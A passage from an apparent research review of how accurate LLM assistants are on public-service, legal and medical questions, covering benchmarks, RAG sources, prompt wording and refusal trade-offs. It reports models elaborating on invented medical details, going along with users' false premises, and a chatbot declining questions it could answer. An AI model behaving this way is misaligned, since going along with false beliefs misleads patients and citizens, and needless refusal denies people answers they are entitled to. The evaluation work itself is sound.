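| GPT-4o | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.956 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.923 | 0.847 | 0.840 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.923 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
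| o3 | 0.960 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.933 | 0.797 | 0.754 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.923 | 0.842 | 0.797 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The typical answer scored well, but every model's mean was lower than its median because some answers scored very badly. For GPT-5.2, the published spread implies that at least three quarters of zero-shot answers scored above 0.85. Its mean was 0.81, so the worst quarter must have averaged below 0.5. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* took a harsher view of these results, which is fair in one respect, because a user cannot tell whether her answer is one of the good ones.

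The ranking also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. The five OpenAI models have the five highest zero-shot medians but five of the six lowest means. The researchers do not explain why these models had so many very low scores.

The models abstained on fewer than 2% of questions in both conditions. The classifier wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, and in the zero-shot test only Kimi K2's abstention rate was clearly higher than these errors could explain. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model with perfect knowledge would never have needed to abstain. The low abstention rates are a problem because the models sometimes gave wrong answers.

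The Open Data Institute published several of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment deadline without requesting the charity's legal form, which determines the correct return and date.

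The charity error fits a wider pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with necessary details removed. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed. Their accuracy fell, but they expressed no more uncertainty than they had on the complete questions.

### Why the score is not a hallucination rate

A true claim counts as unsupported if the expected answer lacks it, so a mean score of 0.81 does not mean that 19% of claims were false. For example, an answer about the Home Heating Grant loses precision if it correctly adds that the person may also qualify for a discount on their electricity bill. Majithia and colleagues compared answers with a short reference because a full GOV.UK page has many conditions that apply to only some readers, and a judge could easily misapply them.

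The judge may also have been too lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16.6 more claims than the expected answer had facts. If a typical expected answer of about 500 characters had ten facts, Claude made about 27 claims. A mean F1@K of 0.873 requires a precision of at least 0.77, so the judge must have accepted about 21 of those claims, though the expected answer had only ten facts. Some facts will have supported more than one claim, but people who inspected the claims found few that overlapped, so the judge probably also accepted claims that the expected answer did not contain.

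The researchers checked 100 outputs from across the scoring process and reported only minor differences between people and the judge, but they didn't give an agreement rate. An overly strict rule and a lenient judge push the score in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown. Comparing the same model's scores under two prompts is safer than treating one score as a measure of absolute accuracy, because much of the distortion should affect both scores.

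### What three examples changed

The few-shot prompt added three example questions with answers, on council tax debt, childcare payments and provisional driving licences. With these examples, the mean score fell for six models and rose for five. The average across all 11 barely changed, from 0.813 to 0.810, although Majithia and colleagues write that average scores were lower.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 answered only 500 questions each because of limits on access, and their scores varied so much that each model's mean has a margin of error of about 0.03, as large as any change they showed. The other seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and five of them did worse with examples. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 0.045 and Kimi K2's rose by 0.054, both far too large to be chance. Because the same three examples helped one model and hurt another,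 an operator needs to test examples on the model it uses and repeat the test when it switches models.

The examples may have worked partly by showing the models how long an answer should be. Five of the six models that made fewer claims with the examples scored lower, and four of the five that made more claims scored higher. The scoring formula could produce this pattern even if no model became less truthful. The earlier answer with 14 claims, four of them unsupported, scored 0.83. A shorter answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but scores only 0.77, because it leaves more out and so has a recall of 5/8.

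### Do shorter answers contain more errors?

In its press release, the Open Data Institute (ODI) went further than the paper, saying that accuracy dropped when researchers tried "forcing models to be more concise and direct". The experiment did not test this. Majithia and colleagues describe the two conditions as differing in the three examples, and the prompt they published already includes an instruction to answer concisely. They call the relationship between length and score indeterminate. On its summary page, the ODI stays closer to the results, saying that models made to say less "sometimes" get more wrong.

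*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the French AI testing company Giskard, tested the effect of telling models to be brief. It used 876 test items based on satirical websites and joke posts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and invented a secret agreement. About half of the items came with a neutral prompt and the rest with an instruction to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the model had repeated the satire as fact.

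Brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting false information, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a model needs space to point out a false premise and explain why it is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

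Many questions to a public service contain a mistaken assumption. Someone might ask, "How do I apply for the Home Heating Grant for my mother in her care home?" A brief answer could describe the form and the deadline without saying that the mother cannot get the grant. Le Jeune and colleagues also found that 10 of the 17 models were up to 15% worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident. An assistant may therefore be less likely to correct someone who is sure that their mother qualifies.

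All of these models date from before mid-2025. A second version of the benchmark added models that reason through a problem before they answer. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that these models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better at rejecting subtle false premises. He reports no new test of brevity.

Other experiments found that brevity can help. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) asked large models for short answers, and their accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. But he tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, which he chose because small models had beaten large ones on them. Since the large models had started from unusually poor results, some improvement was likely under any new prompt. The problems were also mostly school-style maths, science and common-sense questions,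 where a long answer gives a model more chances to switch from the right solution to a wrong one. Short answers did not help the large models catch up on questions about a passage of text.

The most relevant test for a service that uses RAG, in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), had only 50 questions. Researchers supplied the source text and asked for one short sentence, a detailed answer, or simply an answer based on the text. The instruction simply to base the answer on the text produced the most faithful answers, and the request for detail produced the least faithful. Adjusting the scores for length reversed the order, so detailed answers scored best. The unadjusted scores matter more to an operator, because the purpose of the instruction is to change the length.

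Asking for short answers is therefore riskiest when users' questions contain false assumptions, and less risky when the model is given the right page. An operator that needs short answers could tell the model to correct any mistake in the question first, but none of these experiments tested this instruction.

### Whether a small model is good enough

The ODI argues that smaller models often give comparable results at lower cost, and that governments should therefore avoid long contracts for large ones. The results for the two Llama models seem to support this. Without examples, the 8B model, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), scored 0.842, and the 70B model scored 0.847.

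This is weak evidence because Llama 3.1 8B was also the judge, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. With examples in the prompt, the gap between the two models grew to 0.043. The 8B model also had a higher zero-shot mean than GPT-4.1, which is suspicious.

PubHealthBench, a benchmark from the UK Health Security Agency, gave very different results. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Healthy LLMs?*. They built it from 687 government documents on public health, and it has 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. The researchers also had the models answer 760 of these questions, all reviewed by experts, without seeing the options. GPT-4o mini judged whether each of those answers was consistent with the right option and the source text.

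| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 19% |

On multiple choice, the best models beat five people without specialist training, who scored 88% with a search engine and about two minutes per question. The small Llama scores almost as well as the large one on multiple choice, but when it has to produce the answer itself, it gets fewer than half as many right. Citizens do not give an assistant seven options to choose from, so a department that relied on multiple-choice scores would badly overestimate a small model.

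Several differences could explain why CitizenQuery-UK shows no such gap. PubHealthBench passes or fails a whole answer, so one added recommendation that conflicts with the guidance can fail it, while CitizenQuery-UK's F1@K score gives partial credit. PubHealthBench also uses a different judge and includes specialist guidance for clinicians. On its guidance for the general public, the free-answer scores were higher but still far apart, at 38% for the small Llama and 60% for the large one.

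Models hardly ever abstained in CitizenQuery-UK, but a model's abstention rate on one set of questions is a poor guide to its rate on another. GPT-4o abstained on at most 0.4% of the questions in CitizenQuery-UK, but refused about 12% of the reviewed multiple-choice questions in the other benchmark. The 12% is calculated from its accuracy on those questions, which was 92% with refusals left out and 81% with refusals counted as wrong.

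Size is a poor basis for choosing between different families of models. Gemma 3 12B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on free-form answers. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), at the German federal printing company Bundesdruckerei, also found in *MÖVE* that size alone predicted quality poorly. They tested 39 models for the German public sector on ten German-language datasets, scoring summaries, question answering, topic extraction, hallucination, energy use, transparency and political values. No model was best at everything.

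MÖVE also examines its own reliability, including how much its results depend on prompt wording and whether different LLM judges agree. Some of its datasets are private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. CitizenQuery-UK has a private set too, but the 2026 results come from the public data. A department choosing a model would learn most by testing models on its own questions and having people who know the rules mark the free-text answers.

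### Correcting assistants that a department does not run

A government department cannot change the prompt or model behind ChatGPT or Google's AI Overview. Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, argues that the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) should treat such assistants as another channel for its information and focus on the quality of its pages, which it does control.

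DBT found that a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK returned an AI Overview with fees of £13 online and £40 by post. The fees to incorporate a company have been £100 online and £124 by post since 1 February 2026. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, traced the error to an old GOV.UK page that nobody maintained. The main page on registering a company was correct, but the old one mentioned charities and so matched the search more closely.

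Few people would have found that page before, but an AI search tool looks for text that fits an unusual question, regardless of how many people read it. DBT therefore looked for guidance pages that had no current owner, had not been updated in five years and had fewer than 11 views in that time, and found 150. It decided against adding an "out of date" banner because people in its user research had skipped such banners and an AI tool might do the same. Instead it redirected the pages, some of them to the National Archives. One reader commented that the old text could resurface if AI companies' software can read the archive.

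The 150 pages are about 0.02% of GOV.UK, and a page can mislead without meeting all of DBT's criteria. For example, the audit would miss a popular page with an outdated fee. DBT is therefore also testing a plan for it and other regulators to review certain pages at least every six months. Di Tunno says AI tools have also made errors by taking figures from press releases after the policy had changed, even though each release is dated.

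There is little evidence so far that any of this changes AI answers. Microsoft's Copilot used to answer that any holiday home being let must have an energy rating of E or higher. After DBT published a page that brought the relevant rules together, Copilot answered more accurately that the requirement depends on several factors. This is a single question, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot in the meantime. DBT is buying a tool that tracks which of its pages AI answers cite and where those answers are wrong.

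A stronger test would ask each assistant the same questions several times before and after DBT changed some of its pages, and include questions about pages it left unchanged. If only the answers about the changed pages improved, the new content would be the likely cause. The ODI's free software can generate such questions from any government website. The assistants would need to search the web, because a corrected page can affect other models only after their developers train them on newer text.

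## Cancer information chatbots in Japan: how the retrieved source changes the error rate

A public body that runs its own assistant can choose which documents the assistant retrieves. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) tested how that choice affects answers in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*. All three work at Japan's National Cancer Center, which runs the Cancer Information Service, a public website that doctors help write. Reviewers found no hallucinations when GPT-4 answered from that site, but the model declined to answer 40 of 62 questions.

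### Two models and three sources

The researchers built six chatbots, three with GPT-4 and three with the older GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot used RAG to answer from the official cancer site, one answered from the top Google results, and one had no source and relied on what the model had learned in training.

In 2024, each chatbot answered the same 62 questions once, in Japanese. The researchers based 31 of the questions on pages from the official site and the other 31 on posts to Yahoo! Answers, a public forum. They confirmed that the official site did not cover the second set. They gave the models a standard instruction to admit when they did not know an answer and not to make one up.

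According to the abstract, two clinicians reviewed every answer independently. The methods section instead describes one reviewer, who took doubtful cases to a physician with more than 20 years' experience in cancer information.

| Model and source | No hallucination | Hallucination | Declined | Hallucinations, share of all 62 questions | Hallucinations, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
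| GPT-4, official site | 22 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, official site | 28 | 2 | 32 | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4, Google | 22 | 8 | 32 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 36 | 14 | 12 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4, no source | 39 | 23 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, no source | 37 | 25 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Zero hallucinations in 22 answers is a good result, but a chatbot that hallucinates in 13% of its answers would still have about a one in 20 chance of achieving it.

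The researchers also compared the odds of a hallucination, which are the number of answers with one divided by the number without. The odds were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the official site (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 17.5), and 16.1 times as high with no source (3.7 to 50.0). The intervals are wide because the chatbots using the official site produced only two hallucinations. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 made no significant difference.

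### Questions the official site does not cover

The next table splits the results by whether the official site covered the question. The percentages are shares of answers given.

| Model and source | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinations | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, official site | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | None |
| GPT-3.5, official site | 30 | 2 (7%) | 0 | None |
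| GPT-4, Google | 14 | 2 (14%) | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 28 | 3 (11%) | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| GPT-4, no source | 31 | 12 (39%) | 31 | 11 (35%) |
| GPT-3.5, no source | 31 | 15 (48%) | 31 | 10 (32%) |

On covered questions, both sources greatly reduced hallucination. The two models together hallucinated in 2 of 52 answers with the official site, 5 of 42 with Google and 27 of 62 with no source. The difference between the official site and Google could be due to chance.

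On the other questions, the Google chatbots hallucinated in 17 of 38 answers (45%), against 34% for the chatbots with no source. This difference could also be chance, but it gives no sign that web results helped. The abstract reports lower rates for the Google chatbots on these questions than the table does, 19% and 35%, because it includes declined questions in the denominator.

Most of the official site's advantage over Google therefore came from questions its chatbots declined to answer. When someone asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots recommended turkey tail, a claim the reviewers judged unsupported by evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the web pages caused the errors, since Google's results included treatments that Japanese regulators had not approved. They did not check the pages behind each answer, so some errors may have come from the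 models.

### What the researchers counted as a hallucination

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names or events, incorrect information, or claims without evidence that could cause medical harm. Borderline cases depended on the risk of harm. One chatbot's claim that eating a lot of sugar "may potentially" increase the growth of cancer counted as a hallucination despite the hedge. Vague claims that were unlikely to hurt anyone, such as that garlic "is said to" help prevent cancer, were classed separately as "unclear".

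The chatbots gave 35 unclear answers. Counting those as hallucinations would raise the overall rate from 28% to 42% of answers given. The researchers do not report which chatbots gave the unclear answers, so counting them this way might also change the comparison between sources.

The definition does not count omissions, such as a serious side effect missing from an answer about a treatment. The researchers also did not measure groundedness, so they could not tell whether a correct answer came from the official site or from the model's training.

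Two features of the design favoured the official site. The reviewers checked facts partly against that same site, so an answer that repeated it was likely to pass. The covered questions also came from the site's pages, which makes the right page easier to find than if patients had asked in their own words.

### What users gain and lose

Restricting a chatbot to a curated source reduces false answers and increases the number of questions it declines. For GPT-4, the questions on which the restriction prevented false answers were mostly different from the ones it newly declined.

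On the 31 covered questions, switching from no source to the official site cut hallucinated answers from 12 to zero and raised hallucination-free answers from 19 to 22. The chatbot left the other nine questions unanswered.

On the 31 questions the site did not cover, users avoided 11 hallucinations but lost 20 hallucination-free answers. By the calculation used for Assistants A and B in the first section, declining is better if a false answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good. That is very probably true of advice on treating cancer, but it may not be true of answers about daily life during treatment.

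Google was a poor compromise as a source for GPT-4. With Google, the model gave 22 answers without a hallucination, the same number as with the official site, and eight answers with a hallucination. GPT-3.5 gave eight more acceptable answers with Google than with the official site, but also 12 more hallucinations.

The chatbots could have answered some of the questions they declined. GPT-4 declined nine questions that the official site covered, while GPT-3.5 declined only one. The researchers suggest that the search may have failed or that the database was poorly structured. But the two chatbots appear to have used the same search, and GPT-3.5 answered at least six of those nine questions without hallucinating. GPT-4 probably declined some questions even though the search had retrieved passages containing the answer.

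A refusal can also include useful information, but only 18 of the 116 refusals added anything to "I don't know", such as advice to contact a cancer support centre. Nishisako and colleagues suggest prepared replies that explain when a treatment lacks evidence. This would help the person asking about mushrooms, who might otherwise ask a chatbot that recommends such a treatment.

### Legal research tools in 2024

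Each covered question in the cancer trial had a page that answered it, but legal questions often require several sources, some of which may no longer be valid. In 2023 and 2024, companies nevertheless used RAG as a selling point for legal research tools. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

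In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools as they were in spring 2024. A journal published the study in 2025. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not choose ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts and 22 had a false premise.

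People with legal expertise marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. A true statement that cited the wrong case counted as a hallucination, although it might have passed in the cancer trial. They marked refusals and correct answers without citations as "incomplete".

| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
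|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and legal guidance | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guidance by the company's own lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when given no documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

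Ask Practical Law AI is the closest match to the official cancer chatbots, because it searched only a library that the company's lawyers had written and curated. It also left many questions without a full answer. But nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as Westlaw's and twice Lexis+ AI's. A curated library therefore does not guarantee reliable answers when questions go beyond what its pages directly address.

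### How retrieval failed

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out likely causes of the hallucinations. One hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
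| Reasoning error, such as misreading a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Search often returns text that resembles the question but concerns something else. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Another question mentioned an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, but the legal issue was negligence. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Finding the right source would have required identifying the legal issue before searching.

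The problem persists with newer search methods. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026), a test on Canadian case law, includes a question from someone whose ex-partner keeps entering their home and who wants to know what can be done. Two of the systems retrieved a murder case with similar text but reversed roles, in which the police had entered a suspect's home without permission.

A document can be on the right subject and still not apply, because it comes from another jurisdiction or a later decision has overruled it. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but described the overruled decision. Checking only that a cited case exists would not catch this error.

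Sometimes the tool found the right text but the model misinterpreted it. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In other answers, the tool reported the opposite of a court's decision. Such errors are hard to spot because the link leads to a real and relevant case.

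### What newer tests found

No 2026 test repeats the Stanford questions on current versions of the same tools, so there is no direct measure of progress. Rates in other tests range from clearly lower to about the same.

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using three embedding models for the search. Between 3% and 18% of answers contained claims that the retrieved passages did not support.

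Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) of the University of Luxembourg tested eight systems on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 36% of answers, depending on the search method and the set of questions. Most of the affected answers had only one such claim. A small Llama model made unsupported claims in as many as 48% of its answers.

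The 8% figure needs care because the researchers also report a strict rate of 17% for the same system. The strict rate should count only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never be higher than the main rate. The two measures may use different reference texts, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The Canadian test counted claims instead of answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the retrieved documents did not support 8% to 29% of claims, though many of those claims may still be true.

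General assistants have also caught up with some specialist tools. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT and three legal research products answered 200 US legal questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four scored within four points of each other. Neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw took part.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI on a subject closer to public services, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states. Westlaw's tool was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. These figures measure accuracy on a different task, so they do not show that either product has become worse since 2024.

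### Which failures better documents can remove

Better retrieval can prevent many errors that start with the wrong document. When Butler and Butler changed only the embedding model, switching to one sold by their company, Isaacus, GPT-5.2's unsupported answers fell from 18 to 3 in 100, and its correct answers rose from 73 to 93. They worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the right passages, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary questions. Still, the result suggests that a model is more likely to make something up when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer.

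Preparing documents well can keep an assistant from using some rules that do not apply. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool from the same Stanford group, which attaches definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each piece of law. STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly. Many of its errors came from expired rules that were still in the legal code, such as a Michigan benefit formula for claims before October 2000. A public body can label or remove such rules before an assistant retrieves them.

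The same study shows that official documents can be wrong too. The reference answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent six months compiling. The researchers checked 181 cases in which STARA seemed to have found a nonexistent law, and in 135 of them the law was real and the department had missed it. Correcting these cases raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not check the two commercial tools as fully, so the tools' true accuracy may be somewhat higher than their scores.

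One gap concerned people who have to repay benefits. The department's table listed financial hardship as California's only ground for cancelling the debt, but the law has others. An assistant that answered faithfully from the table would leave out those other grounds, even though one might apply to the user. Someone has to notice the gap before better documents can fix it.

Misreading is harder to remove, because it happens after the right text has reached the model. Even with the best embedding model in the Australian test, 5% to 7% of answers were wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem, while Butler and Butler call retrieval the main driver of performance. Differences between the test questions may explain much of the disagreement. Butler and Butler wrote each question so that, as far as possible, a single passage would answer it,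 whereas many of the Luxembourg questions required the model to explain or combine several rules. Better retrieval should therefore help a service more if its users mostly ask for a fee or a deadline than if they describe complicated circumstances.

Questions with a false premise are also difficult, because official pages seldom list rules that do not exist. One Luxembourg question asked how data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. A legal expert wrote another 26 questions with false premises about the same law, and GPT-5 hallucinated on 23% or 31% of them, depending on the search method. The Stanford researchers found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises, but they asked only 22 such questions. A public body can add pages that correct common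 mistakes, such as one explaining that no mushroom is a proven cancer treatment, but it cannot anticipate every mistake.

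## Clinical experiments on prompt wording

A different prompt may prevent errors that better documents do not. Some of the most careful tests of prompts come from medicine, where doctors can check each sentence of an answer and judge whether an error could harm a patient.

### AI-written notes of consultations

Some assistants turn the transcript of a medical consultation into a note for the patient's record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested how changes to the prompt and workflow affected these notes. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

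The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly of mock consultations in primary care. They used GPT-4 throughout, though in one experiment clinicians wrote the notes for comparison. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

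| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 450 notes | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were much more common. The doctors found nearly four omissions per note. The omission rate of 3.45% looks low because it is a share of all sentences in the conversation, many of which do not belong in a note.

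Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact. A negation might be "no allergies" recorded for a patient who had just mentioned one. Someone who later reads only the note cannot detect the error.

### Which changes helped and which made notes worse

The next table compares pairs of experiments. Each figure is a count of errors in 25 notes.

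| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised template and longer style instructions | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Style and heading instructions added to a prompt for notes in JSON | 4 to 3 (all) | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 9 to 54 (all) | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |

The first two changes mainly reduced omissions. The falls in hallucinations, from four to one and from four to three, could easily be due to chance.

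Both successful prompts included a list of specific requirements. One was "Include ALL important negations in the relevant sections", with the absence of a fever as an example. Others were to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to preserve any quantities. Doctors need to know which symptoms a patient does not have, but a model may well drop them from a short summary. A specific instruction makes the model more likely to include these details, which a general demand for accuracy doesn't mention.

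The earlier version of the first prompt did make such a demand, telling the model that "Every decision you take is life or death". The revised version dropped that sentence and the notes improved, but too much else changed to isolate the effect of removing it. Both versions included the rule "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". They also gave the model something to write when information was missing, such as "[NOT MENTIONED]". Without that option, the model may fill an empty heading such as "Allergies" with something plausible.

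Compared with the company's original prompt, the revised one reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. The added detail may explain the increase.

The notes were much worse when the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This experiment produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. The researchers do not explain the result, but a short fact can lose context that the second step cannot recover, such as who said it or whether the doctor was asking or confirming. A new template-based method also produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than the best prompt for ordinary text.

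These experiments are better at identifying harmful changes than at proving that a particular instruction works. The researchers aimed to change one thing at a time, but the first row of the table combines changes to the opening, the template and the style. They also refined the prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the results, so the gains may be smaller on new patients.

They conclude that notes written with their best prompts had lower error rates than those published for human notes. The published rates come from another study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note. Their own comparison was less favourable to the model, as clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI-written ones but fewer omissions.

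### One invented detail in each case

An assistant that answers questions, unlike a model that writes notes from a transcript, may have to decide whether the user's information is right. In 2025 a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, with Mahmud Omar as lead author, tested how models respond to false information. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to several models, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution.

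HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two of the invented terms, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Without the caution, the six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). GPT-4o did best of the six, and the caution lowered its rate from 53% to 23%. Across the models, the caution nearly halved these errors.

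The caution was a warning that the information might be inaccurate. According to HealthDay, it also included instructions to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. It probably works by making the model more likely to question a test named in a case description. Named tests nearly always exist in real medical text, so without the caution, the model is likely to continue by explaining the test's result.

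Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to do so. A better prompt may therefore be enough to correct some of these errors.

Every case in the Mount Sinai experiment contained an invented detail, so its rates do not estimate how often these models hallucinate in normal use. The experiment also could not show whether the caution makes a model doubt real but rare terms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions contain an invented detail. Reducing the error rate on those from 53% to 23% prevents three errors. If the caution also makes the model wrongly reject a real detail in 1% of the other 990 questions, it adds about ten. An operator therefore needs to test a caution on ordinary questions as well as on questions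 with invented details.

### Cautions on newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the same group repeated the test on GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A mitigation prompt reduced its rate to 7.67%. A newer model can thus be more easily misled by default and still respond very well to an instruction. GPT-5 is no longer the latest model, and cautionary prompts, like few-shot examples, need retesting whenever the model changes.

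A larger Mount Sinai-led study published in September 2026 tested brief safety reminders on 20 models. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and that 19 of the 20 models improved. This suggests that reminders work on a wide range of models. But the study measured choices in response to prepared clinical instructions, and a model can make a harmful choice without stating anything false.

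Other instructions that sound equally sensible may do harm. According to Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of a benchmark on false beliefs in users' prompts, telling a model to double-check its reasoning often backfired and led it to agree with a patient's self-diagnosis. This may be because rechecking the question also means rereading the patient's mistaken belief. The Mount Sinai caution instead told the model that the user's information might be wrong.

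The form in which a false claim appears can also affect whether a model accepts it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation, such as advice to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms" of bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Several models accepted this advice as ordinary guidance. The team concluded that the style of a claim influenced the models more than whether it was correct. Warning an assistant about the user's message may therefore not be enough if it also reads uploaded records or retrieved documents.

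### What temperature does

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next token a score, z. Software converts the scores into probabilities, using a formula that Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, set out for engineers:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

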